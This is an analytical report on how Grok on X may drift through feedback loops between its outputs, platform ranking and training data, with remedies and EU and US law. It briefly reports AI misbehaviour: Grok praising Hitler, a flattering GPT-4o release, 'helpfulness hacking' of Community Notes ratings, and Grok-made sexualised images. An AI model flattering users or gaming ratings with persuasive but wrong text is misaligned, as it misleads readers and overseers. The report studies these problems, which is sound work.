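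Evidence on accuracy is similarly hard to interpret. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (June 2025) reported that Grok had trouble checking claims about the conflict, during which fake footage spread widely. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied nearly 1.7 million fact-checking requests made on X to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried outside X agreed with the fact-checkers more often, so the prompt, the thread or the search results may have made the bot on X less accurate.

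Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, says research suggests that Grok's verdicts are right more often than wrong overall and improve over time. Retraining is not necessarily the reason, because a bot with live search will do better on a news story once reliable reports appear, even if its weights stay the same.

### Telling the causes apart

The main explanations for a change in Grok's behaviour predict different patterns.

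| Cause | When the change would appear | Where it would appear | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | Within minutes of the edit | Wherever the company uses that prompt | Restoring the old prompt |
| Other posts in the thread | Immediately | In that thread | Starting a new thread |
| Live search | Once the posts or pages are online | In any answer that uses them | Turning off search or excluding the results |
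| Retraining on platform data | With a new version | Everywhere, including outside X with search off | Another round of training, or restoring the old version |

The table has no row for the owner's decisions because they can affect Grok through any of these causes. Musk could order a new prompt, change what the search returns or choose the training data. His posts can also influence Grok without any order from him, as when Grok 4 searched for his opinions.

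The May failure matches the first row. In July, an edited prompt made Grok more responsive to the threads it was answering, so the prompt and the threads both contributed. The surname problem came from live search. In each case, the company's account is consistent with how quickly the behaviour appeared and stopped. None of these incidents shows that retraining made Grok's values drift.

The public incidents don't rule it out either. People notice a bot that praises Hitler, but they probably wouldn't notice if its chance of leading with the drawbacks of rent control started at 50% and rose three percentage points with each version. The incidents are a biased sample of Grok's changes because they include only the sudden and shocking ones.

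Posts about the July scandal could also have influenced the weights of later versions through the training data. Anyone with access to a later version could test for this by turning off live search, supplying a neutral system prompt and asking the model for its surname a few hundred times. If it answered "MechaHitler" noticeably more often than a version trained before July 2025, text about the incident would be the likely cause.

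### The code behind the feed

Another difficulty is that Grok may influence which human posts people see. X first published much of its recommender's code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the updated code, which runs to about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to what produced it. They also set aside old code that the current system never calls, because otherwise they would have mistaken 36 leftover settings for gaps in the live system.

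When someone opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. If the Grok features are switched on, it attaches 13 labels that Grok has produced for each post. Some mark the post as spam, violent, adult or low quality, and another scores it for "slop". A ranking model then predicts the probability of each of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get the post's score. Grok's labels can affect that score, and four filters can use them to remove a post.

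The published settings may also help explain why so few people see Grok's own replies. The system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it is a reply and by 0.75 again if the viewer doesn't follow its author. Most viewers presumably don't follow Grok, so for them its replies would keep 56% of their score. X can use different values in practice.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points where the trail ends, because the working system depends on something X did not publish. The gaps that matter most here are:

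- the ranking models themselves
- the instructions and model that produce Grok's labels, and the definitions of those labels
- the weights for each kind of engagement, all 30 of which are zero in the published code
- the switches that determine whether the Grok features run at all, which are off in the published code

An auditor can see from the code that Grok could remove a post as spam, and can see which reactions X predicts. The code doesn't show what Grok counts as spam, whether the filter is running, or which reactions X rewards. Other gaps include how X assigns some verification badges and how it selects older videos.

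One of Grok's labels classifies a post as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that lets it affect ranking. But if another switch is on, the system records how many posts of each kind it has shown to each user. Those records would be very useful to researchers studying whether Grok's slant and its users' feeds change together.

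In January 2026, X replaced this system's public code with a separate release that Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. According to PPC Land, a Grok-based model in the new release ranks posts by predicted engagement, and X has dropped nearly all of its hand-written rules. helloai, in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, describes a 15 May update consisting of little more than one such model. "Grok-based" may mean that the ranking model has the chatbot's design but not its weights.

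If Grok does help to rank posts, it could influence future training data far more through ranking than through its own replies. If it wrongly labelled many tenants' posts about rent control as low quality, fewer people would see them, they would get fewer likes and replies, and some tenants might stop posting. The next version would then train on data with fewer tenants' views, even if the developer had removed every word Grok wrote. Ranking could also affect what people post when they have never spoken to Grok, so their posts can't automatically serve as reference data.

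Publishing the labelling instructions would only partly solve the problem. A language model may label the same post differently on another run, so an auditor who repeated the process might not get the label that X used. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors would also need the stored labels.

### Records that would separate the loop from its rivals

The most basic record would be a dated log of which model, system prompt and search settings produced each public reply. Researchers could then see whether a change in Grok's answers coincided with a new version or with an edited prompt. xAI began publishing its prompts after the May failure, but in August 2026 the public collection still dated from 18 November 2025, although Grok 4.3 and 4.5 had both come out since.

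Researchers could run a stronger test if they had access to old versions. Suppose the old version with its old prompt leads with the drawbacks of rent control 50% of the time, and the new version with its new prompt does so 62% of the time. Researchers could then swap the prompts. If the old version reaches 61% with the new prompt and the new version falls to 51% with the old one, the prompt accounts for nearly all of the change. If the new version stays near 62% with either prompt, the change is in the weights.

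Outsiders can already put fixed questions to each version of Grok through xAI's paid API and save the answers, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* did with Grok 3. They have to test each version before xAI withdraws it, and they can't be sure it is the same version that replies on X.

A change in the weights could still have come from a deliberate decision or from events in the news. Researchers would need training logs to link the change to X. The logs would have to show how much of the text came from X, how much of that Grok had written or prompted, and whether likes affected which posts were chosen for training or how the model was rewarded. A dated statement of what the company wanted each version to do would help researchers separate intended changes from drift.

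To measure how far Grok had changed what people wrote, which the logs would not show, X could keep Grok out of some randomly chosen threads and compare the posts there with those in threads where it could reply. X could also give a random group of users a feed that ignores Grok's labels, much as Twitter once kept 1% of its users on an unranked feed. These comparisons would probably understate Grok's influence, because people in both groups would still see Grok's replies elsewhere on X, as well as posts by people who had read them.

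Outsiders might be able to use the 38% of requests that Grok leaves unanswered as a rough comparison group. They could compare what people write after those requests with what they write after similar ones that got a reply. This would work well only if the unanswered requests were a random sample, and they probably aren't, because of usage limits. X restricts unpaid users more than paying ones, so the unanswered threads may contain different kinds of people from the answered ones.

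## Which changes to training break the loop, and at what cost?

A developer can weaken the loop by changing what text the next version trains on, which reactions count as feedback, or how much the model posts. The developer can also set the model's values from outside the platform, with a written standard and tests. Nobody has published a trial of these remedies on a language model in a full closed loop. Most of the evidence comes from image generators, simulated recommenders and Community Notes, the system on X in which users add corrections to misleading posts.

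### Choosing reference data

Fresh data from outside the loop pulls each new version of the model back towards that data, so its contents matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues developed a method for choosing this data at low cost. The developer lists the features it wants to preserve, sets a minimum share for each, and assigns a cost to collecting an example of each kind. A program then searches for the cheapest reference data that guarantees those minimums.

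The guarantee assumes the worst about users. Suppose the model generates pictures and users never choose one of a truck. The only trucks in the next training set are then the ones in the reference data. If reference data makes up a share q of the training set, and trucks make up a share p of the reference data, the method requires

q·p ≥ the minimum share for trucks.

Wei and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, starting with users who preferred airplanes. They set a minimum of 8% for each of four protected classes. An image from a protected class cost 25 to 30 units, while an image of an airplane or automobile cost 1.

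| Reference data | Share of training set | Total cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Designed | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Uniform | 80% | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |

The last four columns give each class's share of the output after 20 rounds. The cheaper uniform mix missed the minimum for all four classes. The designed mix met it and cost 7% more than the cheaper uniform mix, but a third less than the more expensive one, which also met the minimum.

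The formula implies that each protected class made up about 24% of the designed data, so the four together made up about 97%. This is harmless when the classes are frogs and trucks. But if the platform's model had begun to drop tenants' arguments about rent control, the same method could produce reference data made up almost entirely of those arguments. Somebody would also have to decide which views deserve a minimum, and any view they overlooked would have no protection.

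The prices were invented, and Wei and colleagues report one run for each mix. The mixes also contained far too little reference data for the theorem guaranteeing a single equilibrium to apply. The minimum doesn't depend on that theorem, because the reference data resupplies it every round.

### Old text, and text that only looks independent

The simplest reference data is text from before the model's release. Grok can't have influenced posts that people wrote on X before March 2025, when it began answering there. The company already has those posts, so they cost almost nothing to collect.

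Archives go out of date. An archive from 2024 contains nothing about later events, and using it pulls the model back towards old opinions even when people had good reasons to change their minds. If a city adopts rent control and its residents change their views after seeing the results, the archive pulls the model towards the views they held before. A developer could use old text for values and new text for facts, but the same posts usually contain both.

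**New posts by users whom the model has influenced are not reference data**, even if they are plentiful and the users typed every word themselves, because the theory requires a source that does not change when the model does. In the earlier example where users moved towards the model's view, a third of the model's original bias became permanent, although every post was sincere and written by a person.

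This rules out posts that a chatbot edited, and perhaps posts by people who only read what the model's labels promoted. Interviews with people who don't use the platform would be better sources, as would posts from randomly chosen communities where the model neither replies nor ranks posts. Both are expensive, and people in those communities would still read posts from elsewhere.

### Finding the model's own text

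A developer can remove its model's own posts from the training data with almost no effort, because the developer knows which account the model uses. Copies that users paste into their own posts are harder to find, and so is text from other companies' chatbots.

A watermark could help with both. When a model has several suitable next words, it normally picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key determines that choice, and anyone with the key can check whether the words in a passage match it more often than they would by chance. Google uses one such method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini products, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of it.

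In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, the detector caught 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. Many posts on X are shorter than 60 tokens, which gives the detector much less text to analyze. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) also warns that detection does not work well on small samples. The companies' own detectors may do better than the simple one Nemecek and colleagues used, but outsiders can't check this.

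Suppose one post in 100 is a copy of the model's text, and the detector does as well on posts as it did on 200-token passages. Out of 10,000 posts, it would remove 39 of the 100 copies, along with 99 posts that people wrote. The model's share of the data would fall from 1% to about 0.6%, so some of its text would still get through the filter.

Each company also has its own key, so Anthropic can't use its key to recognise text by Grok. A platform that wanted to filter out text from every chatbot would need every developer's cooperation. About 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI-generated content. In September 2026, the European Commission's list (2026) did not include xAI, SpaceXAI or X among the signatories of the section for AI providers, although they could mark their text without signing.

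To detect its own model's output, a developer could more simply store every reply and compare new posts with the stored text. This would catch pasted copies of any length but miss paraphrases, which also weaken a watermark.

Other detectors need no key and look for signs of machine writing in the text itself. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested them on short posts about disasters. It took 3,000 real posts and made three more versions of each: one proofread by an AI, one written by an AI from the same facts, and one that added emotion to the AI-written version. The 14 ready-made set-ups it compared gave a random AI-written post a higher score than a random human one between 40% and 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. At a setting meant to produce few false alarms, the best of them caught 3.6% of the AI-written posts.

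A detector that Zhou and Zhan adapted to disaster posts scored 82%, but much of that came from superficial clues such as hashtags, links and length. When they evened out these differences, its score at telling original posts from plain AI-written ones fell from 73% to 59%. A spammer could make the same changes to avoid detection.

People adapt to detectors. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes such contests as performative, because each new detector changes the behaviour it will later have to detect. Filtering training data with detectors can also create a sampling loop. Nemecek and colleagues note that detectors without a key have flagged non-native English writers unusually often. If a developer drops the flagged posts, the next version of the model will learn less from those writers.

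### Showing posts at random

Data filters don't correct for the fact that likes depend partly on what the platform promotes. A platform can address this by filling a small share of places in the feed at random. The likes in those places don't depend on the model's predictions, so a developer can use them to learn what people respond to, separately from the effect of the ranking.

The same lottery can measure the feedback strength, b. In Hardt's video example, the platform would add a small random amount to the predicted watch times of some videos before ranking them. If each extra predicted minute led to 0.9 extra minutes of real watching, b would be 0.9. Unlike the comparison of three successive versions, this method works even when the news changes, because the news affects boosted and unboosted videos alike.

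*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) defines the effect of feedback similarly, by comparing a recommender that learns from reactions to its own choices with one that learns from reactions to random choices. In the paper's simulations, the one that learned from random data usually made the most accurate predictions. However, it could show users its best choices while learning from random ones, which no real platform can do.

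On a real platform, users have to see the random posts. If one viewer in 1,000 likes an average post, a million random showings produce only 1,000 likes. Random selection would also show users spam and abuse unless the platform removed them first. If the platform uses its own model to remove them, as X may do with Grok's labels, the model influences data that is supposed to be independent of it.

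Random exposure also can't undo a preference shift, because users who have learned to enjoy blunt replies will still like them when they are shown at random.

### Correcting the data afterwards

Krauth and colleagues propose *causal adjustment for feedback loops* (CAFL), a method for platforms that can't add much randomness to their recommendations. It gives more weight to reactions that the recommender was unlikely to collect. In the basic version, the weight is one divided by the chance of showing that item to that user. Suppose the recommender had a 50% chance of showing a tenant a post against rent control and a 5% chance of showing her a post in favour. Her reaction to the first post would count twice, and her reaction to the second 20 times. Over many users, the weighted data comes to resemble data collected by showing posts at random.

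This arithmetic fails when the chance of showing an item is zero, for example when a platform never recommends the same film to someone twice. In those cases, CAFL uses reactions from other times, when the recommender could have shown the item.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the average squared error of the predictions about 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818. The best earlier correction reached 1.896.

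CAFL made users' recommendations less alike in a simulation based on real film ratings, but in a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation it made them more alike than no correction did. Training on random data also made them more alike there, so the feedback loop can't have caused the similarity and may even have reduced it. Chaney and colleagues' own preliminary test, however, had suggested that reweighting makes recommendations less alike. With such mixed results, removing feedback may not restore variety.

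CAFL takes little extra computation because it only changes how training examples are weighted, but the platform must have recorded how likely it was to show each item. Its main guarantee also assumes that a user's response to an item stays the same over time. Krauth and colleagues describe an extension for changing tastes, but it would estimate users' current tastes even if the platform had shaped them.

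### Asking a better question than "did you like it?"

Even perfectly corrected likes are a flawed training signal, because people like things they later wish they hadn't seen. A developer could train on what users say they want after thinking about it.

The evidence that training on stated preferences would break the loop is mixed. In Milli and colleagues' study, feeds built from stated preferences were less angry than the ranked feed but just as hostile towards the other political side. Training on stated preferences can also reward flattery, because people rate flattering answers highly when asked.

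Asking users for feedback a week after the conversation might help, because it could catch regret that a thumbs-up at the time would miss. But few users answer surveys about a reply they read last week, so the developer would get much less data, and from people who may not be typical. The developer would then have to train a reward model to predict everyone else's answers, with the usual risk that the language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

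### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes asks a different question, which is whether people who usually disagree both find a note helpful. Contributors propose notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note to everyone only if it passes this test. The algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

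The algorithm infers viewpoints by finding the numbers that best fit all the ratings. It then selects notes using only the helpfulness term.

Suppose this is used to choose between two replies about rent control, with the first two terms left out. Landlords have a viewpoint of +1 and tenants have a viewpoint of −1. Landlords rate the blunt reply 1 and tenants rate it 0, which fits a helpfulness of 0.5 and a slant of 0.5. Everyone rates the careful reply 0.7, which fits a helpfulness of 0.7 and no slant. If 80% of the raters are landlords, the blunt reply has the higher average rating, 0.8 against 0.7, but the careful reply has the higher helpfulness. A model trained on helpfulness instead of the average rating would gain less by pleasing the larger group.

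Some evidence comes from a live platform, X, where AI systems have written notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the largest of these systems in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Their employer, SpaceXAI, runs it. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of those raters judged helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings.

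One model in this system is a version of Grok trained on what people had previously found helpful. This creates a partial closed loop, in which a model writes notes, people rate notes, and the ratings help train the model. The system also has a faster loop that requires no retraining. Before submitting a note, it compares the note with 100 of its own recent successes and 100 recent failures, and drops the note if it repeats a known mistake.

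The loop has produced notes that people rate well, but those ratings don't show whether the notes are accurate. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which models trained on ratings learn to write notes that sound neutral and persuasive but are wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before any AI writer had trained on the ratings.

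In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, raters judged fewer of the AI-written notes helpful than human ones (13% against 18%), but also fewer unhelpful (1.1% against 4.1%). The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because it submitted its notes later, which left them less time to collect ratings.

The changes that break the loop mainly take up raters' time. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when they challenged a draft's main claim. But the revised notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people took part. A note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, and Miller and colleagues report that 54% of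 undecided notes have fewer.

A scheme that needs agreement is also open to sabotage. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulates a minority of raters who deliberately give helpful notes low ratings. De and colleagues cite research showing that notes tend to appear on topics that are easier to check, so training on the notes would teach a model less about harder topics.

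For value drift, the algorithm's most important gap is that it only compares groups with each other. If the model has shifted the views of landlords and tenants in the same direction, both will approve of replies that match their new views, and the algorithm will count their agreement as helpfulness.

### Staying close to an earlier model

The usual penalty for moving far from an earlier model limits how much any reward, good or bad, can change the new one. Its effect on drift depends on which earlier model the developer chooses.

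With the usual form of the penalty, training shifts the log-odds between two answers by the gap in their rewards divided by the strength of the penalty. Suppose this shift is 0.2 in favour of leading with the drawbacks of rent control. A model that led with the drawbacks 50% of the time would then do so 55% of the time. If the developer measures distance from the latest version each time, each later release adds another 0.2, and the tenth leads with the drawbacks 88% of the time. If the developer always measures distance from the original model, the rate stays at 55%.

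Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment supports the same conclusion. But a fixed anchor limits wanted changes as much as unwanted ones, and it preserves any flaws in the original. A developer could replace the anchor every year or two, after comparing the new one with the old on a fixed set of questions.

### Posting less, and training later

The platform can also limit what the model puts into the loop. Grok's own replies are already a tiny share of its possible training data, so capping their number would mainly reduce the reactions and arguments they provoke.

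Community Notes already uses such a cap. An AI writer must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks, and then gets a daily quota. The quota depends on the writer's *hit rate*, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, divided by all the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4% on roughly the same measure. Of the 65 accounts that began the trial stage, 32 went on to publish.

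This quota protects raters from a flood of bad notes, but it allows the most notes from the writers that please raters best. That makes it an outer loop, like the one in Krueger and colleagues' simulation that favoured recommenders which changed their users. Setting the same limit for every writer wouldn't have this effect.

Reducing amplification can matter more than reducing the number of posts. In the earlier example, an insulting reply settled at a predicted value of 0.6 and a calm one at 0.2, because the insult had a feedback strength of 0.9. If the platform promoted the insult less, so that its feedback strength fell to 0.6, its predicted value would settle at 0.06/(1 − 0.6) = 0.15, below that of the calm reply.

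Under both limits, useful posts reach fewer people. Helpful notes per day have risen by 86% since AI writers joined Community Notes, and Miller and colleagues cite a study in which a note cut later reposts of a misleading post by 46%. A strict limit on AI writers would lose some of that benefit.

A delay between posting and training gives people time to correct mistakes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, half of the successful human-written notes were rated helpful within six hours, and half of the successful AI-written notes within seven and a half hours. A developer that waited even a week before collecting posts could leave out many misleading ones, but its model would be slightly less up to date.

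Waiting doesn't remove the model's influence from existing posts, though, because a post stays the same even if its author's opinion later moves back. To benefit from that shift, the platform would have to pause the model for several months and train only on posts written at the end of the pause. Few companies would accept that for a product people use every day.

### A written standard and fixed tests

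All these remedies still let the platform determine what the model should be like. A developer can instead write down the values it wants and train the model to follow that document. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

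A written standard works like reference data for behaviour, because users' likes don't alter it. The best evidence that such a standard can outweigh platform text is indirect, and comes from Tice and colleagues' experiment with documents that showed AIs behaving well. But a standard has no effect unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

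Drift can also return through the model that judges whether answers follow the standard. If the developer uses its latest model as the judge and that model has drifted, its interpretation of the standard may have drifted too. An older model that the developer never retrains would avoid this, but it would know less about recent events.

The company also usually writes the standard at present, which replaces the accidental influence of millions of users with the deliberate influence of a few employees, or of one owner. Users who distrust the owner may reasonably prefer the accidental influence. Publishing the standard at least lets users see what the company is aiming for, and lets outsiders distinguish deliberate changes from drift.

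A standard can preserve errors as well as good values. If it included the claim that rent control does more harm than good, the model would keep repeating that claim even if later evidence contradicted it. A rule about conduct, such as giving the strongest arguments on each side, would be less likely to become outdated than a rule about conclusions. Anthropic's constitution partly allows for its own mistakes. It generally prioritizes not undermining human oversight over Claude's other aims, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, so people should be able to correct them.

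Fixed tests before each release would show whether the standard is working. They should compare the new version with a much older one as well as with the previous one. With 1,000 answers per version, a rise of one percentage point is hard to distinguish from chance variation, but 20 such rises add up to 20 points. Some questions should imitate users who might reward bad answers, as Williams and colleagues' experiment suggests. Some also have to stay secret, since any that reach the platform may end up in the training data.

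Tests can preserve errors, just as a standard can. If new evidence changes what a careful person would say about rent control, a good model should change its answer, but a fixed test will flag the change as drift. Someone has to decide whether each flagged change was justified.

### Detecting drift that the model caused

Ordinary monitoring tools can detect that incoming data has changed, but not whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes CheckerBoard, a test that can detect this.

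A bank could use CheckerBoard to test whether its loan decisions affect who applies. It would divide applicants into two groups, for instance by income, and replace its model with a fixed pattern of decisions. For the next 1,000 applicants, it would approve one group and reject the other, then keep swapping the two. If applications from a group rise whenever the bank is approving that group, the decisions are the likely cause. A recession might also change who applies, but those changes wouldn't coincide with the swaps.

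In simulations, the test reliably detected strong effects and handled most outside changes, but it did badly when those changes came faster than the swaps. When there was no effect, it still reported one in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set their statistical test to a 1% significance level. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. The researchers had no real data with a known feedback effect, so they added artificial effects to real datasets.

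The test is weakest once a model and its data have settled into a stable state, which is when a developer would most need it, because the data stops changing and there is little left to detect. In one simulation, the detection rate fell when only a quarter of the cases went to a model with its own strong influence.

CheckerBoard looks for changes in the mix of cases. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish this from a change in how cases relate to outcomes. On a social platform, the mix would change if tenants stopped posting, and the relationship would change if tenants kept posting but changed their minds. A version of CheckerBoard for language models would need to measure both.

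The platform would also have to give people answers chosen for the experiment. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their test may be unethical because it requires deliberately wrong predictions. In an equivalent test on a platform, the model would lead with the drawbacks of rent control in some communities and with its protections in others. The platform would swap the two every month and track what people write. Keeping the model out of randomly chosen threads would reveal less about the direction of its influence, but nobody would receive a slanted answer.

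### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Channel | Best evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed reference data | Training data | Image experiment, one run per mix | Someone must choose which views to protect |
| Text from before the model | Training data | Theory, and experiments with small models | Pulls the model towards outdated views |
| Filtering out AI-written text | Training data | 39% of watermarked prose caught at 200 tokens; most other detectors near chance on short posts | Misses most copies and may exclude some groups |
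| Random exposure | Feedback | Simulated recommenders | Worse feeds; can't undo a preference shift |
| CAFL | Feedback | Simulations, with about 9% less error | Needs records of what the platform might have shown; can increase similarity |
| Preferences on reflection | Feedback | Survey of Twitter users | Few answers; people also approve of flattery |
| Agreement across groups | Feedback | Community Notes on X | Raters' time; misses changes that all groups share |
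| Penalty for leaving a fixed earlier model | Feedback | Four-round experiment with simulated raters | Also restrains wanted changes |
| Limits on posting and amplification | Outputs | Quotas in use on Community Notes, with no measurement of drift | Useful posts reach fewer people |
| Delay before training | Outputs and training data | Speed of ratings on Community Notes | Older data; the model's influence on posts remains |
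| Written standard and fixed tests | Set from outside | Indirect, from training on examples of good behaviour | Gives its writers power and can freeze their errors |
| CheckerBoard | Detects the loop without cutting it | Simulations and artificially altered datasets | Deliberately wrong answers; weak once the loop has settled |

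## Can law keep the three channels apart?

The remedies for value drift are voluntary, but European regulators have already made some developers keep certain data out of training. The regulators acted to protect privacy, though their decisions also affect the loop by changing which posts the next model learns from.

Their main tool is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, even data that people have posted publicly. One ground is consent. Another is *legitimate interest*, which requires the company to have a lawful aim, to need the data for it, and not to override the rights of the people concerned. People can object to the use of their data on this second ground. X and Meta both have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for both.

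### Ireland and X

X began processing Europeans' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024. It did not add an opt-out setting until 16 July, and some users got it later, according to CPO Magazine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court for an urgent order, which no lead regulator had done before. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The Law Society Gazette's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024) reported that the case ended in September, when X agreed to keep to those terms permanently.

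Accounts differ on how much X gave up. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) describes a permanent commitment not to train Grok on any EU users' data, and adds that X deleted what it had already processed. The regulator's announcement mentions only the posts from those three months. The narrower reading fits better with the inquiry the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened in April 2025 into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The maximum penalty is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, according to Fortune (2025). The inquiry still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026.

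Deleting posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed this in a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator. The Board accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model. But if a company has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to erase the data or, in some cases, the model.

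The regulator's latest steps concern AI agents, which carry out tasks in a user's email, messages and other apps. According to EconoTimes, X confirmed to POLITICO in November 2026 that it had paused training on information Grok Bot had gathered about other people, a practice the regulator considered a serious concern.

The Data Protection Commission announced on 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), that several unnamed companies had dropped plans to train on private messages. An agent with access to one person's messages can also read messages from other people, who may not know that the agent exists. The regulator considers training on such messages a breach of the GDPR.

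This protects privacy but does little to weaken the loop. Private messages are probably less affected by the model than public posts, because no recommender decides who sees them and the model doesn't answer them in public. The statement doesn't restrict training on public posts, although it reminds people that they can opt out.

### Meta's posts and the Digital Markets Act

In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' posts. The regulator let the plan go ahead in May 2025, after Meta had given people longer notice, simplified the objection form and added measures to remove identifying details.

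A German consumer group then asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started a few days later. In the court's preliminary view, Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

The consumer group also relied on the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. A gatekeeper may not combine a user's data from one of its main services with their data from another without the user's consent. Meta, a gatekeeper, planned to put Facebook and Instagram posts into the same training data. The Cologne court held that this did not count as combining data under the DMA, because Meta would not link a person's Facebook posts to their Instagram posts. On that reading, the DMA restricts building profiles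 of individuals but hardly affects the training of language models.

The DMA's limit on combining data doesn't apply to X. In October 2024 the European Commission decided not to designate X as a gatekeeper, because it was not an important enough route for businesses to reach customers. The decision came before xAI acquired X in March 2025 (SpaceX, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

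### The American order that X wants to end

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. X is instead subject to an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Twitter had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave for account security. In 2022, shortly before Musk bought the company, it paid $150 million and accepted the order, which runs until 2042.

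The order forbids X from misleading people about how it uses their information, and requires it to run a privacy programme that outside assessors check every two years. It doesn't ban training on users' data. It excludes information that users intend to make public, so most of it doesn't cover public posts on X. Private conversations with Grok are more likely to be covered.

X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) asks the FTC to cancel the order, or at least to end it by 31 December 2026. X argues that the people responsible for the original failures have left, that other laws now make the order redundant, and that officials could use it to pressure the platform over speech. X says compliance has cost nearly $17 million since 2022.

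X also argues that the order holds back American AI by taking up engineers' time, slowing product development and creating uncertainty. In this part of the petition, X doesn't identify any training that the order prevents. It points to the AI Action Plan, in which the White House tells the FTC to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and to an earlier case in which the FTC cancelled an order against an AI writing service.

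Twelve states led by Iowa supported the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and 14 other groups opposed it. Senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office that the order was already in force when Musk bought Twitter, and that two Republican commissioners had praised it. If X succeeds, other large technology companies would probably ask for the same treatment, according to Swift's *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* (2026). X argues in its petition that its case differs from that of Meta, which is under a similar order.

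The FTC (2026) took comments until 2 July and said its commissioners would then vote. No decision appeared to be public by early December.

The part of the order most useful for understanding the loop lets FTC staff send X written questions, which X must answer within 14 days under penalty of perjury. X particularly objects to this part. Staff could ask whether X passes likes on Grok's replies to Grok's developer, and what X knows about their use in training. But the order covers only X and the businesses it controls, and X doesn't control the developer. So the FTC might learn what data X handed over but not how the developer used it.

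### The Digital Services Act and Grok's outputs

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals mostly with outputs. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose every year, including risks to elections and fundamental rights, and to reduce those risks. They must consider their recommender systems, other algorithms and handling of data. In principle, this could cover the whole loop of training data, feedback and outputs. A regulator could ask X whether Grok's political slant changes between versions, and whether training on posts from X contributes to the change.

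Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports, and argues that it should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. If platforms can leave out a model because another company in the group developed it, the duty to assess will miss the systems most likely to form a loop.

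The European Commission began investigating Grok in January 2026, after X users used it to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. It also extended an older investigation of X's recommender to cover the planned switch to a Grok-based system. The investigation of Grok was still open in early December. The images also led the Data Protection Commission (2026) to open a second inquiry into X in February, so the GDPR can apply to a model's outputs as well as its training data when they involve identifiable people.

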